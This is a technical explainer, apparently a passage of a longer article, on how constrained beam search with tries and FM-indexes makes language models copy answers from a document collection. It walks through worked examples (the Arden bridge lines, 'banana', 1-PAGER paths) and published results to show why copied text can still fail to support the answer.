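# Unsupported answers from constrained beam search over a document collection, and the effect of requiring evidence first

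## What it means for an answer to be supported by a document collection

Constrained beam search over a document collection makes a language model answer questions with text from a fixed set of documents. The model generates its answer one small piece at a time, and a program blocks any piece that would make the output depart from the documents' wording. The resulting text is fluent and appears in the documents. Engineers build such systems because an unconstrained model can invent a quotation or fact that no document contains.

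A characteristic failure of the method is to output genuine text from a passage that is unrelated to the question, or that mentions the right subject but doesn't answer the question. The reader then gets an answer with a real quotation attached, but the quotation gives no additional reason to believe the answer.

The collection, or corpus, is the set of documents. A passage is a short stretch of one document, often about 100 words, that the system treats as one unit of evidence.

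### Writing one token at a time

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To write, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The part of the output written so far is the prefix. Each token's probability depends on the input and on the prefix, so the probability of a whole output is a product:

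$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the input (the question) and $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ are the output tokens. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities, which ranks outputs in the same order.

Decoding is the procedure for choosing tokens. Checking every possible output to find the most probable one is infeasible because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back, so it misses any good sentence that starts with an unlikely word. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial outputs. At each step, it extends each of them with every possible next token, ranks the results by total probability, and keeps only the best few. The number it keeps is the beam size, and a beam size of one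 is greedy decoding.

For open-ended writing, most systems now use sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities and gives more varied text. But when the answers are short and factual, sampling often produces the same one again. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from a small open model, and 30–50% of the shorter outputs repeated an earlier one. Beam search avoids this repetition because its candidates are distinct by construction.

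Constrained decoding adds a rule. In the general definition that *ChopChop* (2025) gives, the text must remain completable after every token: some way of continuing it must still satisfy the rule. When the rule is "stay inside the collection", the prefix has to occur somewhere in the documents, and any token that would break this gets a probability of zero. (A compressed index called an FM-index finds the permitted tokens quickly.)

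A collection of four lines is enough to show one step:

```
1  The bridge at Arden opened in 1931.
2  The bridge at Arden closed for repairs in 1974.
3  The ferry at Arden stopped running in 1931.
4  The bridge at Colby opened in 1958.
```

The question is "When did the bridge at Arden open?", the beam size is two and, for simplicity, each word is one token. Suppose the beam currently holds "The bridge at Arden", with a probability of 0.40, and "The bridge at Colby", with 0.05. The model scores the next word for both. These are the leading candidates, with invented numbers:

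| Partial output | Next word | Probability of the word | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge at Arden | was | 0.45 | 0.18 | blocked |
| The bridge at Arden | opened | 0.30 | 0.12 | kept |
| The bridge at Colby | was | 0.45 | 0.0225 | blocked |
| The bridge at Arden | closed | 0.05 | 0.02 | kept |
| The bridge at Colby | opened | 0.35 | 0.0175 | dropped |

The word "was" had the highest product, but the rule blocked it because no line continues that way. "The bridge at Arden was opened in 1931" would still have been a good restatement of line 1. The rule allowed line 4, but it was dropped because it ranked third and the beam holds only two. Line 2 remains in the beam although it cannot answer the question, because the rule does not distinguish it from line 1.

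Real systems behave the same way. *From RAG to RICHES* (Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski, 2024) traces a run on the question of when the Marathon bar became Snickers. The output was a sentence from the collection giving the year 1990. As the model generated this sentence, the constraint blocked several continuations that the model had ranked higher.

Models given the documents and asked to quote them exactly can still miscopy. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce stretches of contracts, scientific articles, code and random character sequences from their input. Models across families and sizes made errors, mainly by inserting a plausible wrong token in the middle of the stretch or by copying past its end. A program that adjusted the models' scores during copying raised the average rate of exact matches by about 35% in relative terms.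 Blocking everything outside the collection is a cruder method, but it guarantees that any output occurs in the collection.

### Occurring, being relevant, supporting, being true

That guarantee is easy to overrate, because four properties of an answer tend to run together:

- the answer string occurs in the collection;
- the passage offered with it is about the question;
- the passage supports the answer;
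- the answer is true.

The Arden lines show how each can hold without the next. Suppose a system answers "1931" and offers line 3. The string occurs in the collection, but the line is about a ferry. Even if line 1 is accurate and the answer is therefore true, line 3 doesn't support it. If the system instead answers "1974" and offers line 2, the passage is about the right bridge and contains the answer string, but it doesn't show that the bridge opened in 1974. Finally, if line 1 is wrong and the bridge opened in 1932, the answer "1931" offered with line 1 is fully supported but false.

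Blocking tokens guarantees only that the copied text occurs in the collection. In *1-PAGER*, Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2023) describe a system that writes a series of key phrases and then an answer, under a constraint that guarantees at least one document contains them all. Their task definition also requires the document to be relevant to the question and to give evidence for the answer. They rely on the model's training to meet these requirements, and they did not directly evaluate the quality of the evidence.

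A genuine quotation can be useless as an answer. In an example from the RICHES paper, the question was who holds the world record for the most world records. When the decoder had to copy a Wikipedia sentence, it produced a grammatical one about how many Twitter followers an unnamed man had in January 2021.

The middle two properties cause trouble even for people who know the difference, because a computer can instantly check whether a passage contains a string, but deciding whether the passage supports an answer takes judgement. In *RetroLLM*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) needed examples of good evidence to train a system of this kind. They accepted a passage only if it contained the known answer and a second language model judged that it answered the question, since the string check alone would have accepted passages like the ferry example.

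### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of support, which it calls attribution to an identified source. A statement is attributable to a passage if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this passage, …" once the statement is filled in.

The test applies to complete statements, and a short answer is rarely one. In the running example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that he was 25. A rater first uses the conversation to expand the reply into a sentence that stands alone, "Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out." The passage gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. A string search for "25" would match only the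 day of the month he was born, which has nothing to do with his age. A reader who does the subtraction will still agree that, according to the passage, he was 25.

So support allows inference, but how much is less clear. Rashkin and colleagues list hard cases without settling them. In one, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to be judged is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and some readers will not. The definition refers to a "generic hearer", but the experiments used five trained raters per item and took the majority view. Under their strict instructions, every part of the output had to follow from the source, and misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail was enough to fail it. Raters also had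 to decide whether they understood the output before they saw the source, because people who can see the source are tempted to use it to make sense of vague wording.

The test does not check whether an answer is true. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) defend this omission in *Attributed Question Answering* because judging whether a claim is factual is hard for all but the simplest questions, whereas a reader who can see the passage can decide how far to trust it. An answer faithfully drawn from an unreliable document therefore passes. Rashkin and colleagues accept this and treat source quality as something to measure separately. For anyone running such a system, choosing reliable documents is a separate safeguard.

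A supported answer, then, is one that a reader could conclude from the evidence shown, whether or not it is true.

Scoring systems on support instead of correct answer strings can reverse their ranking. Bohnet and colleagues measured how often each system's answer matched a reference answer, and had raters judge on 1,000 questions whether the accompanying passage supported the answer. One system first searched for a passage and then answered from it. It matched the reference 41.1% of the time, and raters found support for 65.5% of its answers. In another, a model with 540 billion parameters wrote an answer and a Wikipedia address from memory, and the system then picked a paragraph from that page. It matched more often, at 50.1%, but raters found support for only 46.0% of its answers. Across all the systems, the correlation between the two measures was a modest 0.45. The measures differed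 partly because some reference answers were out of date or listed only one of several acceptable answers.

### Two meanings of "confident"

Unsupported answers from such systems often look confident. "Confident" here can mean that the decoder scored the text as highly probable, or that the wording is assertive, with no "probably", "might" or "I don't know".

An answer can have a high score or assertive wording without being supported. If a user asks the four-line collection who designed the bridge at Arden, no line answers the question, but the decoder still has to copy something. Line 1 may well score high, since it is a likely way to begin a text about that bridge. The score measures how expected the words are, and no step in computing it compares an answer with a passage. Assertive wording is even easier to produce without support, because copied text keeps its author's tone. At the step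 in the table, line 2 had a product of only 0.02, but if it ended up ranked first, the reader would see a sentence that expresses no doubt. Its author was sure about some repairs, not about the answer to the question.

A model's stated confidence and the probability it assigns to its answer also correlate only weakly. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, then compared the ratings with the probability each model had given to its chosen option. On individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence averaged 25–60 percentage points above token probability on the same items, and 60–78 points above accuracy. It remains unclear which signal better predicts a correct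 answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites comparisons that reached opposite conclusions, and finds that the better predictor can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

Those studies asked models for a rating, whereas *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) examines their wording, using puzzles where it is clear what the evidence supports. In one, a pencil is in the red, the white or the blue box, and it is not in the white one. The evidence supports only that it might be in the blue one. On such puzzles, the small model Qwen3-4B expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence about the object, 27% when it had the option of answering "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. The percentages will not carry over to the strongest current systems, since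 they come from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and Mazzaccara and colleagues point to findings that larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce the problem. But the model's wording sometimes went beyond the evidence even though the puzzle gave it everything it needed in two sentences.

### Three kinds of system, and the task

In closed-book answering, the model answers from what it learned in training, without consulting any documents. The answer may well be true, but it comes with no passage that a reader could cite as its source.

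In a retrieve-then-read system, a separate search system finds passages, and the model answers with them in its input. The reader can see a passage, but the model writes freely, and its answer need not follow from the passages.

In the third approach, the model writes out evidence from the collection, such as phrases, sentences or single facts, under a decoding constraint and gives its answer in the same run. 1-PAGER, RICHES and RetroLLM all take this approach and differ mainly in what the model has to copy.

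Bohnet and colleagues define a task in which a system takes a question and returns a pair: an answer and a pointer to a passage that should support it. Closed-book answering cannot do this on its own because it returns only an answer string. Their definition requires a pair for every question, but no pair drawn from those four lines could be right for the question about the designer of the Arden bridge. Given a question and a collection, the system should therefore either return an answer with a passage that supports it or abstain.

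## Indexing the collection and blocking text that does not occur in it

Before generating each token, the decoder has to find which tokens can follow the current prefix somewhere in the collection. Scanning all the documents at every step would be far too slow, so engineers build an index once for the decoder to use. A prefix tree is enough when the model copies from a fixed list of strings, such as document titles. Copying any stretch of any document requires a more compact index, such as the FM-index that 1-PAGER and RetroLLM use.

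### A prefix tree for a fixed list

A prefix tree, or trie, stores a list of strings by merging their shared beginnings. Each node stands for a prefix, and each branch leaving it is a token that can come next. To find the permitted tokens, the program starts at the root, follows the branches that match the output so far, and lists the branches leaving the node it reaches.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Retrieval with Large Language Models*, put every Wikipedia title into a trie and asked a model to name the article that would answer a question. To write the title "Testamentary Capacity", the model first picks "Testament" from the tokens that can begin a title. It must then choose between the next node's two branches, "and" and "ary". Choosing "ary" gives "Testamentary", and the model continues until it picks a token that marks the end of a title.

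A trie is limiting because every string has to start at its root. A trie of the four Arden lines would permit "The bridge at Arden opened" but not "opened in 1931", because no line begins with "opened". To let the model start anywhere, an engineer would have to add every suffix of every line: the whole line, the line without its first word, and so on. A 100-token passage has 100 suffixes, which total 5,050 tokens before the trie merges shared prefixes.

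In *Autoregressive Search Engines*, Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues (2022) rejected the trie for this reason. They also rejected the inverted index used by ordinary search engines, which maps each word to the places where it occurs, because it cannot efficiently look up phrases of arbitrary length. Their system, SEAL, introduced the use of an FM-index to decode arbitrary substrings. A small language model writes short strings that must occur in the collection, the index finds the documents containing them, and a separate model reads those documents and answers. Jain and colleagues later used the same kind of index in 1-PAGER.

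### The FM-index, worked through on "banana"

Ferragina and Manzini introduced the FM-index in 2000. It can find every occurrence of any string, and it also replaces the text, which a program can rebuild from the index. To construct one for "banana", add an end marker, $, that sorts before every letter. Then write out all the rotations of "banana$" and sort them alphabetically:

| Row | Sorted rotation | First column | Last column |
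|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $banana | $ | a |
| 2 | a$banan | a | n |
| 3 | ana$ban | a | n |
| 4 | anana$b | a | b |
| 5 | banana$ | b | $ |
| 6 | na$bana | n | a |
| 7 | nana$ba | n | a |

The index keeps only the first and last columns. The first is in alphabetical order, so a count for each letter is enough to describe it. The last, "annb$aa", is the Burrows–Wheeler transform of the text. Since each row is a rotation, its last letter comes just before its first letter in the text.

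The rows that begin with a given string always form one unbroken block, because the rows are sorted. The search finds this block by starting from the string's last letter and working backwards. Pockrandt, Ehrhardt and Reinert (2016), in *EPR-dictionaries*, give the rule for one step. If the string $P$ occupies rows $a$ to $b$, then $P$ with the letter $c$ in front of it occupies rows

$$[a', b'] = [\,C(c) + \mathrm{Occ}(c, a-1) + 1,\;\; C(c) + \mathrm{Occ}(c, b)\,]$$

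Here $C(c)$ is the number of letters in the text that sort before $c$, and $\mathrm{Occ}(c, i)$ is the number of times $c$ appears in the first $i$ rows of the last column. For "banana$", $C(a) = 1$ and $C(n) = 5$. The search for "ana" takes three steps:

1. For "a", the block is every row that begins with "a", rows 2 to 4.
2. For "na", count the letter "n" in the last column. It appears zero times above row 2 and twice by row 4, so the block runs from 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 to 5 + 2 = 7.
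3. For "ana", count the letter "a". It appears once above row 6 and three times by row 7, so the block runs from 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to 1 + 3 = 4.

The block has two rows, so "ana" occurs twice. The counting works because the copies of a letter appear in the same order in the first and last columns. The rows that begin with "a" are sorted by what follows that "a". The rows that end with "a" are also sorted by what follows that "a", since what follows a row's last letter in the text is the beginning of the row.

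### Getting the letters that come next

A decoder writes from left to right, so it needs the letters after a match, but the last column gives the letters before it. In rows 3 and 4, the last column holds "n" and "b", which precede the two occurrences of "ana". The letters that follow "ana" are in the middle of the rotations, which the index doesn't keep.

The remedy is to index the text backwards. As Pockrandt and colleagues explain, searching a text from left to right is the same as running the backward search on the reversed text. A comment in the documentation of SeqAn, a software library for sequence analysis, notes that "the indexed text is reversed". Reversing "banana" gives "ananab$", whose sorted rotations have the last column "bnn$aaa". The letter before a match in the reversed text is the letter after it in the original, so the permitted letters are now in the last column:

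| Output so far | Block of rows | Last column in the block | Permitted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2–4 | n, n, $ | "n", or the end of the text |
| an | 6–7 | a, a | "a" |
| ana | 3–4 | n, $ | "n", or the end of the text |

Each new letter costs one update of the block, and the program never has to repeat the search from the beginning.

A diagram in the SEAL paper shows this arrangement with words. After "carbon", the last column holds "tax", "dioxide" and "atom", and the model may write only one of those. The last column holds the following tokens only if the text is reversed, which Bevilacqua and colleagues don't mention. The RetroLLM appendix explains this step incorrectly. Li and colleagues search for "ana" in the unreversed "banana$" and correctly read off "n" and "b" as the preceding letters, but then state that mapping these to the first column gives the following letters, "n" and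 "$". That mapping would only return "n" and "b" again. The example hides the problem because "ana" is the same in both directions. An engineer can catch the mistake by having the decoder write "ba". If the index was built from unreversed text, the search will be for "ab" and will find nothing.

In a real system, the units are tokens, which the program sorts by their vocabulary IDs. A separator token between documents prevents a match from spanning two documents.

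### The decoding loop

With the index in place, constrained beam search needs only a few extra lines. Each partial output carries its own block of rows:

```
beam = [ (empty output, score 0, all rows) ]

repeat for each step:
    candidates = []
    for each (output, score, rows) in beam:
        allowed  = distinct tokens in the last column of rows
        logprobs = model(question, output)
        set logprobs to minus infinity for tokens not in allowed
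        for each token in allowed:
            new_rows = backward-search step(rows, token)
            add (output + token,
                 score + logprobs[token],
                 new_rows) to candidates
    beam = the K highest-scoring candidates

return each output with the documents its rows point to
```

Minus infinity is the logarithm of zero, so these tokens have zero probability and are blocked. The pseudocode leaves the other scores unchanged. Some programs rescale the permitted tokens' probabilities to sum to one (renormalisation), which can change the ranking of candidate sequences.

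SEAL runs this loop for ten steps with a beam size of 15. It also uses something the index provides for free, since the number of rows in a block is the number of times the string occurs in the collection. A very common string says little about which document is wanted, so Bevilacqua and colleagues weighted each string $n$ for a question $q$ by

$$w(n, q) = \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{P(n \mid q)\,(1 - P(n))}{P(n)\,(1 - P(n \mid q))}\right)$$

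where $P(n \mid q)$ is the model's probability for the string and $P(n)$ is its number of occurrences divided by the number of tokens in the collection. A string gets a high weight if the question makes it much more likely than its frequency would suggest.

The test used Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, and about 21 million Wikipedia passages. When passages were ranked by the model's probability alone, the top 20 contained the answer string for 60.2% of questions. Weighting by frequency raised this to 65.8%, and adding up the weights of several strings found in the same passage raised it to 76.2%. This measure checks only whether a passage contains the answer string, so a passage like the Arden ferry line would count as a success.

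SEAL was also tested without the constraint. The model wrote freely, and any string that the collection didn't contain was then discarded. The result was still 76.2%. SEAL writes many short strings for each question, so it can lose some and still have others to use. A system that has to produce one long quotation would lose its only string if a single token were wrong.

### What the index costs

SEAL's index of the 21 million passages took 8.8 GB, less than the 13.4 GB of plain text. A popular system that searches by comparing numerical representations of passages needed 64.6 GB. Building SEAL's index took about six hours on a single processor thread.

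Much of the saving comes from the last column, which compresses well. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes an FM-index for internet-scale text, puts the compressed column at roughly a quarter of its original size for natural-language text. The index also has to map each row to its position in the text, and it saves more space by storing only a regular sample of those positions.

The time needed to look up continuations doesn't grow with the collection. If $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, listing every permitted next token takes time of order $|V| \log |V|$, and finding a string of length $|n|$ takes time of order $|n| \log |V|$. The last column is stored in a wavelet tree, which splits the vocabulary in half at each level. Counting a token takes one quick count per level, or about 16 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Pockrandt and colleagues removed this dependence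 on vocabulary size and made searches 2.6 to 4.8 times as fast as other available implementations. But they were working on DNA, which has four letters, and the extra space their method needs grows with the size of the alphabet.

On the 3,610 questions in the Natural Questions test set, SEAL took about 16 minutes with a beam size of 5 and 35 minutes with a beam size of 15, or roughly a quarter of a second and half a second per question. Bevilacqua and colleagues attribute only a limited part of this time to the constraint.

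**Restricting the search to some documents.** Finding the permitted next tokens can take more work when the text must come from a subset of the collection. This restriction applies to 1-PAGER at nearly every step, because each key phrase it writes narrows the set of documents from which the next one may come. The index sorts its rows by their text, so the rows of any one document are scattered among those of the others. The last column shows that a token follows the prefix somewhere in the collection, but to find out whether it does so in a permitted document, the program may have to check many rows one by one.

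Jain and colleagues reduced the computation by caching repeated lookups and training the model to choose phrases that leave few matching documents. When a step was still estimated to need too much computation, they let the model write it without constraint. Fewer than 1% of outputs were then absent from the collection, and a final check can remove them. Even so, they describe inference as computationally demanding and suggest that the task may need a new data structure.

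Other systems avoid the problem by building smaller indexes. Wang and colleagues first have the model pick titles with the trie, then build a new FM-index over only the two best documents. The model copies just 16 tokens using this index. The program then finds those tokens in the document and extracts a 150-token passage starting there, which saves most of the decoding time. Li and colleagues build a separate index in advance for each of about 3.2 million documents.

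Language models run on accelerators such as GPUs and TPUs, while an FM-index or trie usually sits in the CPU's main memory. At each step, the accelerator has to send its partial outputs to the CPU and wait for the list of permitted tokens before it can continue. Jain and colleagues name this communication as one reason for slow inference.

In *Vectorizing the Trie*, Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026) measured the delay and almost eliminated it for one kind of constraint. Their system, STATIC, helps YouTube recommend videos. A model with 3 billion parameters writes a video's identifier as eight tokens, and the constraint limits it to about 20 million recent videos. An ordinary trie in main memory added 31.3 milliseconds to each step, more than twice the time the model needed. STATIC was 948 times faster, adding 0.033 milliseconds, or 0.25% of inference time.

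STATIC stores the same trie in a form that suits the accelerator. Su and colleagues number every node and make a table with a row for each node and a column for each token. Each entry gives the node that the token leads to. Almost all entries are empty, so they store only the filled ones, in three arrays. To find the permitted tokens, the program reads one continuous stretch of memory. Accelerators work best when every calculation has the same shape, so the program reads a stretch of the same length for every node at a given level of the trie and masks the surplus when a node has fewer branches. For the first two tokens, where most possible combinations occur, a full table is faster.

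This solves the speed problem more readily for titles and other short identifiers than for free text. STATIC is still a trie over a fixed list, and it needs about 90 MB of accelerator memory per million eight-token strings. SEAL's 21 million passages of 100 tokens contain about 2 billion positions where copying could start. Storing an eight-token string for each position would take about 190 GB at the same rate, over twenty times the size of SEAL's index. The model could still copy only eight tokens at a time.

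### When the form doesn't match

The index compares token numbers, so strings that look alike to a reader may not match. Jain and colleagues give an example from 1-PAGER. The question was "who sang i ran all the way home", and the right document was titled "Sorry (I Ran All the Way Home)". Without the constraint, the model's first choice began with "I Ran All the Way Home", which is the right song. But the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, treats "(I" and "I" as different tokens. The search for the phrase without its bracket therefore found nothing, and the decoder fell back on phrases the model had ranked lower.

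The model's knowledge and the collection were both sound, and a person searching for the title would hardly notice the bracket. Jain and colleagues partly fixed the fault by changing some of the training answers to include the punctuation around them in the documents, so that "I Ran …" became "(I Ran …". The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 26.4% to 28.7%. They add that 1-PAGER needs much more work to cope with variations in tokenisation. An engineer who switches to a model with a different tokeniser also has to rebuild the index, because the old token numbers no longer apply.

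A model's habits of style can do far more damage. Wang and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version at writing the title of the right Wikipedia page. On Natural Questions, the base model scored 57.77 out of 100 and the chat version 1.94. Wang and colleagues blame the polite openings that chat models learn, such as "Sure!". These openings don't match any title, so the constraint blocks them and the model must choose among tokens to which it gave very low probability. Another model, tuned to follow instructions but without reinforcement learning from human feedback, still scored 52.24, so the problem doesn't affect every tuned model. It is still worth checking how a model begins its answers without the constraint.

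### What the index guarantees

If the program applies the constraint at every step, each copied string occurs in the collection, and the index can give its position. But a short string can occur in several documents, and the decoder can continue it with text from the wrong one. Suppose a decoder with an index of the four Arden lines starts copying at "at Arden". The index permits "opened", "closed" or "stopped" as the next word, and "stopped" comes from the line about the ferry. The decoder can therefore answer a question about the bridge with "at Arden stopped running in 1931" without violating the constraint. If it had started with "The bridge at Arden", the index would have excluded the line about the ferry.

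Longer strings don't solve every case, because the meaning of a sentence can depend on text outside it. Bevilacqua and colleagues warn that a model can misquote a document by copying a statement that the document repeats only to criticise it. They recommend that applications let users check the original text.

Showing the original text requires choosing a document, but the index doesn't always identify a single one. When a copied string matches more than one document, Wang and colleagues take the first, and Jain and colleagues pick one arbitrarily for their evaluation. Either method could give the ferry line as the source for the answer "1931".

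## Choosing which parts of the output must be copied from the collection

An engineer who has built the index still has to decide when the decoder should use it. The program can apply the constraint to the answer alone, to some keywords and the answer, or to whole sentences of evidence, and let the model write the rest freely. The four Arden lines and the question "When did the bridge at Arden open?" show what each choice still lets through:

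| Text the model must copy | What the rule guarantees | A failure it permits | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | "1929" | A plausible year with no source |
| The answer | The string occurs somewhere in the collection | "1974" | A plausible year, still with no source |
| Keywords and the answer | At least one passage contains all of them | "bridge at Arden » 1974" | The right bridge and a year, with no words to connect them |
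| A whole sentence | The sentence occurs as written | "The bridge at Arden closed for repairs in 1974", then the answer "1974" | A sentence about repairs |

None of these rules excludes 1974. A tighter rule mainly makes the mistake easier to see, because a reader shown the whole sentence can notice that it has "closed" where the question has "open".

### Free text, with matches found afterwards

If the model may write anything, a program can search the documents for its wording afterward. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model's own training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the parts of a response that appear word for word in that data, keeps the long ones made of uncommon words, and ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation.

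Even after this filtering, many of the matches are irrelevant. On 98 conversations, a second language model judged 63.3% of the top-ranked documents relevant, and 55.1% of the top five. The rest were off topic, too general, or too short on information to judge. The second model rated only relevance to the topic, so the share of documents that support the response may well be lower. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as evidence or citations for the response.

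### Copying only the answer

The next step is to let the model answer only with strings from a list. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* to measure what models learned in training. Ordinary scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because its wording differs from the reference, for example when a model gives the short name of the Paris transport company and the reference has the long one. A list with one fixed name for each person, place or thing removes that problem.

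The list comes from YAGO, a database of facts. For "Which teams has Lionel Messi played for?", the program collects every team that YAGO records for any player and puts the names in a trie. The model can then write one or more names, separated by a special token. The constraint therefore guarantees that each name is spelled as it is in YAGO and is roughly the right kind of answer, in this case a team.

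On 19,137 questions, Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 score of 32.3 without the constraint and 46.0 with it. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's names that are right) with recall (the share of the right names that the model gives). Precision rose from 32.7% to 50.0%, so about half of the names were still wrong, although every one was valid. El Hamdani and colleagues illustrate the method with an output that includes a valid but wrong name. Its answer to the Messi question lists Inter Miami, Paris Saint-Germain, Barcelona and the Spanish national team, but Messi played for Argentina's national team.

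Some of the improvement comes from the short list of candidates, which makes a question easier, as in a multiple-choice test, rather than from revealing knowledge the model already had. When the list held all 3.6 million names instead of only those that fitted the question, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 35.8, so most of its 13.7-point gain came from narrowing the list. The 8-billion-parameter version gained more from the full list, which raised its score from 20.8 to 29.1, than from narrowing, which added 3.9 points.

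Some of this may not require blocking tokens. On questions whose candidate lists were short enough to fit in the input, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.5 when it read the list and wrote freely, and 33.0 under the constraint. Reading the list gave higher recall and lower precision. For the smallest models, the constraint worked much better than reading the list.

The output in all these runs is a name without a passage, so a reader cannot tell which half of the names are correct. A list of valid names is useful when the answer must match an entry in a catalogue or register, but it provides no evidence that the entry is the right one.

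### Copying keywords and the answer

1-PAGER, which Jain and colleagues published in December 2023, ties the answer to a passage. The system is now old and was built on Google's T5-XXL model, but it is a useful example because its tests separate the effect of the constraint from the effects of training and of reading the passage.

The model writes a search path, a sequence of short strings from the collection. Each string keeps only the documents that contain it. If $D$ is the collection and $k$ is a keyword, the documents that remain are

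$$\mathcal{F}(D, k) = \{\, d \in D : k \text{ occurs in } d \,\}$$

and after the path $k_1, \ldots, k_t$ they are

$$D_t = \mathcal{F}(D, k_1) \cap \mathcal{F}(D, k_2) \cap \cdots \cap \mathcal{F}(D, k_t)$$

The last keyword is the answer. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the path "Economy of India » Agriculture » 23%" first narrows the collection to documents that contain "Economy of India", then to those that also contain "Agriculture", and then to those that also contain "23%".

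At each step, the decoder permits a token only if it continues the current keyword in some remaining document. On the Arden lines, the keyword "bridge at Arden" keeps lines 1 and 2. The next keyword may start with "1931", "1974" or any other word in those two lines, but "ferry" and "Colby" are no longer available. If the model writes "1974", only line 2 remains and the path is complete. The definition requires only that the strings occur in the same document, so they can be in any order and in unrelated sentences.

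The constraint doesn't ensure relevance, so the model has to learn it in training. For each training question, Jain and colleagues took a passage known to answer it and extracted strings of up to five words as candidate keywords. They discarded those that were too rare or too common and scored the rest by how well they fitted the question. They then added keywords to a path until fewer than ten passages matched, and put the answer at the end. This produced 310,000 paths for 55,000 questions.

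The choice of keywords made a large difference. The trained system's answers exactly matched a reference 22.6% of the time when simple word-overlap rules built the paths, and 28.7% of the time when a language model scored the keywords and most paths began with the document's title. The decoder enforced the same kind of constraint in both cases.

The main results come from Open-NQ, a version of Natural Questions in which the system has to find the relevant documents itself. The passage score is the percentage of questions for which the top passage counted as correct. The reader is a separate model that receives the question and the full text of one passage.

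| System | Exact match | Passage score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book model | 26.8 | – |
| 1-PAGER without the constraint | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| 1-PAGER | 31.7 | 46.3 |
| 1-PAGER's passage, given to a reader | 34.2 | 46.3 |
| A standard search system's passage, given to the same reader | 35.6 | 46.5 |

Exact match rises in three nearly equal steps from the closed-book model to the reader. Writing a path before the answer adds 2.5 points, even though the model can invent the keywords. Jain and colleagues compare this gain to the benefit of writing out reasoning steps. The constraint adds 2.4 points, and reading the passage adds another 2.5.

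The constraint raises the passage score by 17 points, partly because a freely written path may match no document. It therefore improves the system's ability to point to a passage far more than it improves the accuracy of the answers.

The last step, from 31.7 to 34.2, exposes a weakness in the design. 1-PAGER never reads the passage it selects. It writes the answer from the question, the path so far and a list of permitted tokens, without seeing the sentence that contains the answer. The reader, which has that sentence, does better.

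With no further training, 1-PAGER scored higher than the standard search system with its reader on two question sets from other sources. Its exact match was 20.5 on WebQuestions and 36.4 on CuratedTREC, compared with 17.3 and 35.0 for the standard system.

**When the constraint lowered accuracy.** The results above use a beam size of five. With a beam size of one, exact match was 29.0 without the constraint and 28.7 with it. A difference of 0.3 points is only about 11 of the 3,610 test questions, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the expected gain had clearly disappeared. Jain and colleagues looked at the losses and found two main reasons:

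- The collection consists of 100-word passages, and sometimes no single passage contains both the answer and the context that the question needs. A model that has memorised the answer can write it freely, but the constraint may block it.
- After the first keywords, few documents remain, and there may be no good string left to choose.

A larger beam helps when the decoder runs out of good strings, because it can keep a path that scores lower at first but leads to better documents. It cannot restore context that a passage lacks. Raising the beam size from one to five added 3.0 points with the constraint and 0.3 without it, which suggests that running out of good strings was the more important problem.

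### "Isle of Wight » 1890 » 1890"

A path generated by 1-PAGER can provide little evidence for its answer. In one error, the system was asked "when did the isle of wight become an island" and wrote "Isle of Wight » 1890 » 1890", giving 1890 as its answer. The reference answer was "During the last Ice Age".

Every part of this output satisfies the rule. "Isle of Wight" keeps the documents that mention the island, and "1890" keeps those that also mention that year or contain the number in some other sense. The answer then repeats the second keyword. Since every remaining document already contains "1890", the final step removes nothing:

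$$\mathcal{F}(D, k_1) \cap \mathcal{F}(D, k_2) \cap \mathcal{F}(D, k_2) = \mathcal{F}(D, k_1) \cap \mathcal{F}(D, k_2)$$

A passage about a railway, a hotel or a royal visit would fit the path equally well if it mentioned the island and the number. Such a passage would not support the claim that the Isle of Wight became an island in 1890. The path's keywords do not express the relation the question asks about, because none of them concerns the sea, the mainland or the formation of the island.

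In other cases the repetition is harmless. Asked about the meaning of the harp in Ireland, 1-PAGER wrote "Harp » national symbol of Ireland » national symbol of Ireland". The last step again removes no documents, but the repeated string gives the harp's meaning. A path for a question about the television series *Grey's Anatomy* has the keyword "season consists of 24 episodes" followed by the answer "24", so a reader can tell from the keyword alone that 24 is the number of episodes in a season.

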